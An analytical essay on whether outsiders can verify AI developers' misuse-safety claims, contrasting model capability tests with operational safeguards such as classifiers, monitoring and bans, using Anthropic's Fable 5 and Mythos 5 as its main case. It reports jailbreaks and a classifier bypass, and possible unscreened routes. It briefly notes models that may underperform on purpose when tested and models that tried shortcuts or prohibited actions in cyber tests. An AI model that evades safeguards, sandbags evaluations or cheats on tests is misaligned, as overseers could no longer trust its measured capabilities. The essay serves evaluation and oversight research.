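# Which AI safety claims outsiders can check: model capability tests and operational access controls

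## What developers claim about misuse, and who checks it

Companies that build powerful AI models publish their reasons for thinking a release is safe. Many of these reasons concern misuse, such as using a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some are capability claims, which describe what a model can or cannot do when someone tries to make it do something harmful. For example, a company may claim that its model cannot design a new virus. Others are operational claims, which describe how the company's systems and staff handle real traffic, accounts and incidents over time. A company may claim that a filter screens every request, or that staff close the accounts of people who ask for such a virus. Governments, customers and the public have an interest in both kinds of claim, but outside evaluators can check capability claims much more easily.

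### From the account to the log

Most people use the strongest models as a hosted service. The weights, the numbers from training that make up the model, stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and users send text to those computers over the internet. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, serves them through its own apps, a programming interface (API) for software developers, and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

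A company can learn something about who is making a request from the account used, though sometimes not much. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

An input classifier, a separate model, then reads the request and blocks or flags text it classifies as dangerous. Requests that get through go to the main model, which is trained to refuse some of them itself. An output classifier reads the answer and can block it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (word fragments) without using too much computing power or blocking too many harmless users.

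The company may keep a log of the exchange, which offline monitoring can review with more time than a live check allows. Anthropic describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find accounts whose requests seem harmful only in aggregate. Staff can warn the account holder or close the account, and they try to stop fraudulent sign-ups. They also watch hacker forums and messaging platforms for abuse that the automated systems missed.

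Developers change how much weight they give each of these stages over time. In May 2025 Anthropic described offline monitoring as a way to spot jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards) in use. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company had since given such monitoring less priority for chemical and biological misuse because it found it not actionable enough. In June it announced that it would retain all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly, according to the launch post, to defend against attacks that run across many requests.

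A user sees the text she typed and the text that came back. If a classifier intervenes, she may get a notice or a refusal with a category attached. She does not see the score the classifier gave her request or the threshold for intervening, and when an answer arrives normally, she cannot tell whether a classifier ran. A business that builds a product on the model can also see its own customers' requests, but nobody else's. Only the developer and those it gives access can see all the traffic, the monitoring and the record of bans.

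### Arguing from inability and arguing from the gate

A developer can argue that misuse is unlikely because the model is too weak to give dangerous help (the inability argument). Alternatively, the developer can concede that the model may be strong enough, but argue that safeguards keep such help from people who would misuse it (the gating argument).

Anthropic's February report makes two arguments about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic argues that its weaker models would add little catastrophic risk even if a malicious person had full access to them, an argument that does not depend on classifiers. The company is uncertain how much stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 could help a person with basic technical training, so its argument for those models relies on safeguards: real-time classifiers, manual vetting of customers who want an exemption from them, payments to hackers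 who report jailbreaks, a search of the dark web for jailbreaks on sale, and security for the model weights.

The gating argument can fail in many more ways, and Anthropic lists a good number of them. An attacker might find or buy a jailbreak, pose as a trusted customer, steal a trusted customer's access key, or steal the weights. The output classifiers might go down for a while, letting harmful questions get answers. There are also many exemptions. In February, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 of them, a few hundred other users had them, and a separate government product for people with US security clearances ran without required classifiers. So claiming that the gate works also means claiming that the company, or someone it relied on, judged all these people correctly.

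A developer that relies on access controls to argue that a model is safe has less reason to measure precisely what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models acknowledges that where the company thinks its mitigations keep risk low, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the answer matters less. This is a sensible way to spend an evaluation budget, but it may leave less published evidence on capability for the models whose capabilities are most worrying.

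### One model, released twice

Anthropic's June models are an unusually clear example of the gating argument because they have the same weights but different safeguards. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners, at first the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and work on building frontier AI. The Glasswing partners get the model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

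Cybersecurity screening has two steps. A probe monitors all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works). Anything it flags goes to a classifier that is itself a language model, and the two results together determine whether the request is blocked. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request automatically goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user is notified. Through the API, a blocked request is refused by default. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

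A test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, shows most clearly how much the gate holds back. The model is given known crashes in Firefox 147 and must turn one into a working exploit, in a test set-up without the browser's sandbox. Mythos 5, with safeguards off, succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A Fable 5 user who asks for this kind of help should therefore get it at the level of Opus 4.8, unless they get cleanly past the classifiers, in which case they have Mythos 5.

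Some of Anthropic's claims are hard to classify because they describe what a model can do but depend on its safeguards. After the export controls ended, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, provides no unique offensive capabilities, and gave its safeguards as the reason. Both products use the same weights, so whether the claim is true depends entirely on whether the classifiers run and withstand attempts to bypass them.

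Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and relies on safeguards to prevent this. For novel weapons, it judges that the model is not a substitute for the scarce experts such a project would need. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it added new biology classifiers in case the model is more capable than it judged. It also concedes that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

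Anthropic has continued to offer one model in two configurations. Its *System Card* (2026), from September, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 this way, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, does the same for the next pair. At that point, organisations could apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so the access controls now include an admissions process as well as a set of classifiers.

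### The checkers and what they get to see

Several kinds of outsiders examine these claims. Governments have set up technical institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic names both as outside evaluators of its models, along with the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Developers also pay red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weak points, and run bug bounties open to approved freelancers. In February, Anthropic was offering up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole field of dangerous questions.

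Regulators are in a different position because they can give orders. The government imposed the June export controls after learning of a report in which researchers at Amazon, a business partner that sells access to Claude through its cloud, got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed no capability that weaker models lack, but the finding still led to two models being taken off the market within days of their release.

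All these people rely mostly on what the developer itself has written. A system card accompanies each major model and reports tests of that model; the June one runs to more than 300 pages. A risk report covers all of a company's models and the safeguards around them. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the August edition has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found a lot in it that the company had no obligation to disclose. He also noted that it covered events only up to 15 July, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. Threat intelligence reports cover misuse that has actually happened, but only the cases that somebody noticed. Anthropic's September report (2026), for example,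 describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

Even outsiders' findings tend to reach the public through the developer. UK AISI tested the cyber skills of Mythos 5 and the safeguards of Fable 5, and its conclusions appear in Anthropic's system card. CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards appears in Anthropic's announcement. Readers have no particular reason to suspect either passage, but they are still relying on the company being tested to report the results. They also cannot always repeat the tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations that the public API does not offer, and that this is common across the industry.

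Access largely determines what a checker can establish. Anyone with an account can test the public product, but only with its safeguards on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessment goes no further than public information and public products. With safeguard-free access, testers get a version with classifiers and refusals switched off or reduced, so they can tell whether a model is unable to help or is declining to. UK AISI had this kind of access to early versions of Mythos 5. Other testers see internal documents. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report with redactions, METR received the redacted text and commented on whether the company had been right to remove it.

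Access to the weights would allow the most thorough testing of the model itself, since testers could retrain it and inspect its internals. But the weights come without the classifiers, which gives a developer a reason to withhold the weights even from friendly testers. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors access to training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, with more access for audits meant to provide more assurance. They write that such access now usually depends on individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the results.

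Testers with safeguard-free access or a model's weights can study the model, but they can't see other users' traffic, which many of the developer's claims are about. Anthropic made both kinds of claim in its June 2026 publications. It reported that Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials, which is a claim about the model. It also said that a probe screens all cyber traffic, that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger the safeguards, and that it logs every time a person views retained conversations and deletes those conversations after 30 days in almost all cases. Which of these claims could a sceptic confirm without taking Anthropic's word for it?

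## What makes a safety claim independently checkable

Whether a sceptic can confirm a claim without taking the developer's word depends on what counts as confirmation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for testing and certification vocabulary, defines verification as confirming that something is true by providing objective evidence. It defines independence as freedom from another person's or organisation's control or authority. Under this standard, a hired consultant's audit of a company counts as the company's own work if the company controls it.

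A checker who is independent in this sense may still get all her evidence from the company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR was free to disagree with any of it, but all of it came from Anthropic. Independent verification therefore requires both an independent checker and evidence that does not rest on the word of the party making the claim.

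### Publishing, repeating and vouching

When a developer is transparent about its safeguards, outsiders have a better idea of what to check, but they may still be unable to check it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Seven published quantitative safety results, and six compared the safety of different versions. None of the nine published information that would let an outsider verify that the system it serves is the one its safety documents describe.

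Sharing more documents with fewer people has the same limitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for third-party verification of its deployment safeguards. The company had said it might show unredacted publications to vetted red teams or government agencies, but this offer did not specifically cover whether the safeguards were good enough.

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability as getting consistent results on the same question with new data. For a model test, an outsider could rescore the developer's transcripts, which can catch scoring mistakes but requires her to trust that the transcripts are genuine and complete. Or she could collect her own evidence by running the model on new tasks that call for the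 same skill.

An outsider can verify a claim by replicating the original test or by using a different method. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) puts verification by an independent party at the third of its four levels and repeatability, a more demanding standard, at the fourth. It notes that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

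An exact replication of a test can also repeat its mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes rerunning a test from reviewing its method. A reviewer might ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Getting the same score again wouldn't answer that question. Many operational claims can't be checked by rerunning anything, because they concern past activity that can't be repeated, such as the traffic a company handled last May.

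ISO/IEC defines attestation as a statement that somebody has demonstrated that the requirements are met. The statement is called a declaration if the company issues it and a certification if a third party does. Either way, readers who rely on it are trusting the issuer, and should want to know what evidence the issuer examined. In the least demanding kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would take the company's representations largely at face value, so a certificate from that audit would be signed by an independent party but still rest mostly on the company's word.

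### The argument and its premises

The case for thinking that outsiders can check capability claims but not operational ones goes like this:

1. A claim is independently checkable to the extent that an outsider can get evidence for it without relying on the developer's word.
2. A capability belongs to a model, and outsiders can test the model.
3. An operational claim concerns events over a period of time, on every route to the model, in systems that only the developer runs.
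4. The evidence about those events consists of the developer's own records.
5. Therefore, outsiders can check capability claims and cannot check operational claims.

The argument also depends on treating a developer's records as statements by the developer. That is roughly right, because the developer decides what its software records and which logs to hand over. Still, a log is less likely to reflect wishful thinking than a paragraph in a risk report, because software writes it automatically, and faking one consistently takes some work.

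Premise 1 may seem to rule out capability claims too, because the developer controls access to the model. METR could examine the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) only because those companies let it. Even ordinary customers need permission, and Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or forbid some competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside evaluation.

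A test can require a developer's permission without relying on the developer's word. If a tester is given access and sees the model write a working exploit, she doesn't need the developer to tell her that it can. She may still have to trust the developer about other things, such as which version of the model she has. Evidence can also depend on developers' statements in less obvious ways. METR (2026) found that monitoring models' written reasoning was likely to work, based partly on companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. METR also had other evidence, including experiments, but an outsider can't easily observe what a company intended during training.

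A developer that controls access can also admit testers only when it expects to do well. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal of access against a company if it lacks adequate justification. I think premise 1 still holds if "the developer's word" means its testimony rather than its permission, though few real tests require no testimony at all.

Premise 2 is more plausible for claims that a model can do something than for claims that it can't. A tester who sees Mythos 5 write one working exploit knows that the model can do it. If every attempt she sees fails, the model might still succeed with a better prompt or further training. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that testing a model's behaviour is enough to show that a capability is present. But they deny that it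 can show that a hidden property is absent, because a model that conceals the property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

The inability argument relies on claims that a model cannot do something, so the ease of proving that models can do things doesn't help a company that makes this argument. But premise 2 does give outsiders a good chance of catching a false claim of inability, since a single success refutes it.

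Premise 3 leaves out the operations that outsiders can probe. Anyone with an account can send Fable 5 a forbidden request and see whether a classifier blocks it. With the developer's permission, a tester could open an account, misuse it on purpose and time how long the ban takes. These tests produce evidence about operations, and a single unscreened request would refute the claim that a company screens every request. But the tester sees only her own traffic, on the routes open to her and on the days she tests.

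The developer doesn't hold all the records. Cloud companies that resell a model, business customers and victims of misuse may each have some. Their records can contradict the developer's account of particular events, but each party sees only its own part of the traffic.

The conclusion is too strong, because outsiders can't fully check some capability claims and can partly check some operational ones. It is still partly right, which is easier to see in an imaginary case where outside testing goes as well as possible.

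### Two developers and a private route

Suppose two developers, A and B, offer the same model with the same classifiers, and both say that the classifiers run on all traffic. A is telling the truth. B has a private route to the model, open only to people it invites, and no classifier runs there. On every route an outsider can use, the two systems respond identically. (Models answer with some randomness, so "identically" means that each possible answer is equally likely from both.)

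Even a tester with unlimited time and money can't tell A from B. Her first query has the same chance of getting any given answer from either developer. Whatever the answer, she has the same basis for choosing her next query whichever developer she is testing, and this holds for every later query. Any method of turning her results into a verdict is therefore as likely to clear B as A.

She still learns something when her tests find nothing. Suppose she starts out 60% confident that a developer guards every route, with a 10% chance of a gap on a private route only and a 30% chance of a gap on a public one. If her tests would certainly find a public gap and they find nothing, she should now be about 86% confident that the developer guards every route. She should also raise the chance of a private gap from 10% to about 14%, because the odds between those two possibilities remain six to one.

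This proves that no number of outside queries can establish a claim about all traffic. A checker with a different kind of access might still be able to establish it. An auditor who could inspect B's servers might find the private route, an employee might report it, and cryptographic proof might one day show what software handled a request.

The example also doesn't prove that real gaps are this well hidden, because it assumes that no outsider can reach the route. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to the unscreened platforms. Among that many people, someone might notice the gap and talk about it.

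Capability claims have the same problem. Seth and Sankarapu's point about concealment amounts to the same thought experiment with two models instead of two developers. In both cases, more queries of the same kind won't help. But a tester who suspects that a model has a hidden skill knows what to examine, and with the model's weights she can retrain it or inspect its internals. If she suspects a hidden route instead, she doesn't know where to look and may need access to much of the company to rule one out.

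Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of its inspection system, explained in an article for the IAEA (2003) that the older system could reliably check whether a country's declarations were correct, meaning that the declared material was where the country said it was, but had limited ability to check whether they were complete. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in the early 1990s showed how much this limitation mattered.

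The agency then gained access to more sites and more information, and began comparing each country's declarations with satellite images, trade data and environmental samples. Even so, Hooper wrote that inspectors can't effectively judge whether a declaration is complete without a high level of cooperation from the country. South Africa cooperated through a long and difficult process that eventually succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first but did so less as problems surfaced, and in 2003 the agency still could not say whether the country's initial declaration was complete.

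A developer's claim that classifiers run on all traffic is a claim about completeness. The comparison with inspectors who collect environmental samples probably overstates what AI auditors can check, because they have no obvious equivalent to collect outside the company. It does suggest that inspectors can make progress on verifying completeness if they have enough access and the company wants to pass.

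### Three differences of degree

How easily outsiders can check a safety claim depends on who holds the evidence, whether the claim is about one case or all cases, and how soon the evidence becomes outdated. Capability claims tend to be easier to check in all three respects, but there are many exceptions.

Whether outsiders can check a safety claim depends partly on who holds the evidence. Some evidence is open to anyone with an account, and some exists only inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that risks that depend on a developer's live infrastructure and internal practices are difficult, or even impossible, to evaluate directly and securely from material the company can share externally.

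One example is enough to confirm that a model can do something. If the claim is that a model never does something, or that a classifier always runs, one counterexample refutes it, but no number of examples can confirm it. An auditor can estimate a rate, such as how often safeguards trigger, from a random sample of sessions, provided the list she samples from includes all of them.

Weakening "all" to "most" makes a claim more likely to be true, but can make it harder for outsiders to test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company expanded its offline monitoring to cover most other forms of internal use of its frontier models as agents. If the claim had been "all", one unmonitored session would refute it. To refute "most", a critic would need to know roughly how much internal use there is and how much of it Anthropic monitors.

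**Some findings go out of date sooner than others.** If a tester sees a particular set of weights produce an exploit, that finding will always be true of those weights. A finding that they can't produce one is less durable, because someone may find a better way to elicit the ability. Findings about safeguards can go out of date even sooner. After launch, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block far fewer harmless requests, and checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful content. But a block rate measured at launch applies to the old version.

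Changes like this can also be unannounced. Abraham and Bucknall call these silent updates, which include undisclosed changes to a classifier or to the rules that route requests between models, even if the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

ISO/IEC uses "verification" for claims about events that have already happened and "validation" for claims about intended future use. Validation confirms only that a claim is plausible. Someone could in principle verify the claim "Our classifiers ran on all traffic in September", but "Our classifiers run on all traffic" is partly a promise about the future, and that part can only be validated.

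The table applies these distinctions to eight sample claims. The last column assumes an outsider who can test the model but has no access to the company's internal records.

| Claim | Who holds the evidence | One case or all | How soon it goes stale | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model can exploit this known software flaw" | Anyone who can test the model without safeguards | One case | Never, for the same weights | Confirm it with one success |
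| "The model scores below X on this test" | Anyone with the model and the test | One test, one set-up | When the weights or set-up change | Confirm it by rerunning the test |
| "The model cannot help design a new virus" | Testers hold part; nobody holds all | All attempts | When someone finds a better method | Refute it, but not confirm it |
| "The classifier blocks 95% of our attack set" | The developer, unless it shares the set | A fixed list of attacks | When the developer changes the classifier | Confirm it, given the set and the classifier |
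| "No universal jailbreak works" | Anyone who attacks the system | All attacks | When someone invents a new attack | Refute it, but not confirm it |
| "The classifier runs on all traffic" | The developer | All routes, all the time | With any change of configuration | Refute it on public routes only |
| "Fewer than 5% of sessions trigger the safeguards" | The developer | An average over all sessions | When users or thresholds change | Neither confirm nor refute it |
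| "Banned users do not return" | The developer holds part; nobody holds all | All banned users | Every day | Refute it by getting back in after a ban |

Two of these claims are about the same classifier but need different evidence. An outsider with the attack set and access to the classifier can check the 95% figure in an afternoon, because it measures robustness to a fixed list of attacks, much like a test score. But she can't learn from that check whether the classifier was running on any particular customer's traffic at the time.

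The claim about banned users is unusual because even an honest developer may not know whether it is true. If someone returns with a new name, payment card and internet address, the company's records may show only a new customer. An auditor with complete access to those records could count the returning users the company caught, but not the ones it missed.

Developers can make their safety claims easier to check by narrowing them, but narrower claims do less to justify a release. For example, the claim that a model cannot help design a new virus would be a strong reason to think a release is safe, if anyone could establish it. An outsider can establish that the model scores below X on a particular test, but this supports the release only if a model with that score really couldn't help design a virus. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent parties can't reproducibly check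 it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't justify drawing the developer's conclusion from what the test measured. A developer that publishes its test and gives outsiders the model can make its result reproducible, but the result may still not support its conclusion.

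## Rerunning a capability test

Suppose a developer reports that its model tried 60 times to write a working exploit for a well-defended program and failed every time. It had decided beforehand that a success rate above 10% would be dangerous, so it concludes the model needs no special safeguards. An outside evaluator wants to know whether to believe this.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions an outsider can serve. In confirmation, she checks the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing their design, or examining the argument from the results to the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, she tests the model with her own methods. In supplementation, she provides expertise or labour the developer lacks, as when a virologist helps write a biology test. This may greatly improve the test, but it does little to reassure a sceptic, because the virologist is helping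 to produce the developer's evidence.

METR assessed the robustness of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max using its own measure, the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimated this at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. OpenAI had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

Confirming a result by rerunning the test is harder to arrange. OpenAI says in its safety framework that it will work with third parties when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, but it makes no explicit general commitment to have anyone repeat its tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework 25% on this point. Even willing assessors seldom repeat every test. According to the Forum, they more often rerun those with results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold.

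### Matching the original run

The evaluator first needs the same model or one very close to it. Developers save many versions of a model during training, which can differ in ability. UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and the later one in 6 of 10.

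Those numbers alone are weak evidence of a difference. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would turn up in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the later version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who receives a different version from the one in the developer's report may therefore get a different score without either party having made a mistake. (Whether the public gets the version she tested is a separate problem.)

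She also needs the exact prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for third-party evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends keeping prompts fixed when comparing results but adapting them to the model when finding out what it is capable of. A prompt that suits the model badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one. In the imaginary case she has reason to do both. She could check the developer's figure by using its prompts, then try better ones, which might show whether the figure understates what the model can do.

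The model's tools and settings can matter as much as its prompts. A model that writes exploits usually works inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and keep notes. The evaluator needs the same scaffold and limits on time and text as the original test. She should also record who hosts the model, because the Network warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. If she leaves the safeguards on, she may mistake a refusal for inability.

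Next she has to decide how many attempts to make and how to count them. A model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because hosts process requests in batches. One common score, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, gives this example in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

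Scoring an exploit can be simple because software can check whether it works. To score written answers, the evaluator needs the rubric and the grader, which is often another language model. The Network recommends comparing a model grader's scores with human scores on a representative sample. The evaluator also needs to know what counts as a complete answer, as one outside rerun showed.

OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, explain that OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, recommends asking for all the correct answers, which is considerably harder, but it published this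 recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's format may have been too easy to show o3's improvement over o1.

Finally, the evaluator compares her result with the developer's figure and threshold. Suppose she matches the developer's setup exactly and gets 3 successes in 60 attempts. This refutes the claim that the model can't write the exploit, but it doesn't show that the developer's figure was wrong. If both runs had the same underlying success rate and produced three successes between them, all three would fall in the same run about a quarter of the time. Her result also doesn't settle whether the model is over the threshold, because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 1% to 14%.

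Exact replication is often not feasible. The Forum says that a near-identical model and full documentation of the original procedure are hard to obtain. A complete rerun takes a lot of time and computing power, and the developer may be unable to share its methods without exposing dangerous information, trade secrets or infrastructure that it can't open securely. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a 28-item standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They concede that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate every result, since some results depend on private models, scaffolds or tests.

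An imperfect rerun can still be useful. The Forum notes that following someone else's documented procedure often exposes coding errors, scoring biases or unexpected sensitivity to small prompt changes. If the evaluator gets a very different score, at least one of the two parties has learned something about its test.

### What sixty failures establish

Suppose instead that the evaluator's rerun also produces 60 failures. How high could the model's real success rate be? Call the chance of success on each attempt p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all 60 is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

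(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the model's true success rate were higher than 4.9%, a run of 60 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The developer's threshold was 10%, so the evaluator has good evidence that the model falls below it for this task and this set-up.

At a success rate of 4.9%, somebody who made 14 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 failures in a row, and to bring it below 0.1%, 2,995. Whether rates this low matter depends on what happens to an attacker when an attempt fails. An attacker can keep trying when looking for flaws in a copy of a program on his own computer, but may get caught on the second attempt against a bank's live network.

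The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a badly configured tool cuts off every attempt after ten minutes, the 60 failures all have the same cause, and they are almost no evidence of how the model would do with a working tool. More attempts won't fix this, so the evaluator has to read the transcripts to find out why the model failed.

Sixty attempts at one task also provide different evidence from one attempt at each of 60 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, warns that common ways of analysing test results may conflate different notions of performance, such as the score on a fixed list of tasks and the expected performance on all the tasks of that kind that an attacker might face. Estimating the second requires a list that represents all those tasks.

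*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a real run of zeros. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and it never got as far as running code of its choice on the target. By the same formula, 0 in 41 gives an upper bound of about 7%. That bound applies only to flaws that these 41 fairly represent, which may not include flaws in hospital software.

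The institutes' result of zero is more informative because the strongest models succeeded on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, which shows that the tasks were possible and the test could register a success. If every model had failed, the evaluators couldn't have ruled out a broken test.

Kimi K3 also attempted The Last Ones ten times and completed it once. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes concluded from the single success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access. They also noted that the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If the model's true success rate is one in ten, a team making ten attempts would see no success about 35% of the time.

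### Reasons a later attempt might succeed

The bound holds only for the elicitation the evaluator used, including the token budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests, run with the security company Irregular, that gave models much larger token budgets than usual on cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The institute estimates that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which would put the imaginary model above its 10% threshold.

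An attempt with the larger 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. UK AISI recommends that evaluators report the limits they set, so that readers can tell a weak model from one constrained by those limits. It tested only cyber tasks, and says METR's results suggest the same gains may not appear in all software engineering.

A test can substantially underestimate a model's capabilities even if each shortfall in its set-up seems trivial. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers misjudge AI capabilities, illustrates this with a test that falls short of the best available set-up in nine respects. If each shortfall leaves 95% of the model's performance, the test will measure only 63% of what the model can do. At 90% each, it will measure 39%. These figures are illustrative, because real shortfalls interact and can offset one another.

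Stein-Perlman collected cases in which this seems to have happened to developers. On part of a test of AI research engineering, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it, so the set-up appears to have mattered about ten times as much as the upgrade. Anthropic had said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. When outside researchers redid some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but that Meta's tests didn't justify saying so. He chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is.

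A model might also fail because it has noticed that it is being tested. The Network's guide warns that cues in a prompt can change a model's behaviour, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. If a model underperformed on purpose, further training that rewards success at the task might recover some of the hidden ability, but an evaluator couldn't be certain of recovering all of it.

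The model could also later succeed at the task it failed 60 times in the evaluator's test if someone builds a better scaffold, connects the model to specialist software or fine-tunes it (trains it further) on examples of the task.

None of this affects a success, provided it was genuine. The Decoder reports, in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, that all five models in one set of cyber tests tried shortcuts or prohibited actions. A model might find a solution file left in the test environment or look up the answer online, so the evaluator has to read the transcripts of successes as well as failures. She can also make a model look more capable than it is if she keeps adjusting the prompts until it passes the questions she will report. The Network recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

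### A model that anyone can retrain

Outsiders have the best chance of rerunning a capability test when the developer publishes the model's weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download. OpenAI's own tests found the model below the company's thresholds for dangerous capability, but an attacker could retrain a downloaded copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it.

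*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with its open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It first trained gpt-oss to comply with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left the model's general abilities intact. OpenAI then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialised data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. It trained another for hacking, on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a system or a piece of code.

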